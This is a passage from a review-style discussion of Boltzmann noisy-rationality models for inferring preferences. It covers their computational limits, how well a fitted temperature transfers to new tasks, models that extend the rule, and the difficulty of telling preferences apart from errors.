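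The model also takes little compute when a backward pass is possible, as on a road network. This advantage does not extend to every planning problem. In the maze with keys and gems, the Boltzmann calculations failed to converge even though the maze has only about 100,000 states.

The model's other main advantage is that it can predict behaviour in a new task without new data, as in the closed-bridge example. Laidlaw and Dragan agree that it has this advantage when people are close to optimal, and they designed the policy distribution to keep it. The best direct evidence for transfer is the pricing experiment, where a temperature from one game predicted behaviour in another. However, fixed temperatures have also failed to predict behaviour across games.

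Studies of simpler choices give some support to models of noisy optimisation. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compared a model in which people nearly maximise a fixed preference with several models of systematic departures from rationality. For all but a few people, the nearly rational model gave more precise information about what they wanted than an exact fit of any rival model. The choices were between items on a list, though, so they didn't involve the difficulty of planning.

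Evidence from sequential choices is less favourable to the Boltzmann model. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) found that the closer a model's policy was to optimal, the less it matched people's behaviour, unless the model also included a lot of noise. Models in which people carried over a simplified version of earlier experience fitted better. A high fitted temperature may therefore mean that people are solving an easier problem than the modeller assumes, rather than choosing carelessly.

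Many of the repairs keep the exponential and add to it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models the choices of language models by combining a Boltzmann rule with a tendency to repeat actions, occasional random lapses, and a probability ω of looking only one step ahead. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which people weighed the time a shortcut would save against the mental effort of leaving a familiar path. This is the trade-off in the model of costly deliberation, with the familiar path as the default.

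Allowing more kinds of error can make preferences harder to infer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors if any pattern of errors is possible. A commuter who always takes the slowest route might like that route, or might want to save time and choose wrongly every day. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest allowing only errors that would make sense for an agent with limited time and memory. An observer could then also give more weight to choices made after longer thought, which the Boltzmann model cannot do unless the temperature depends on thinking time.
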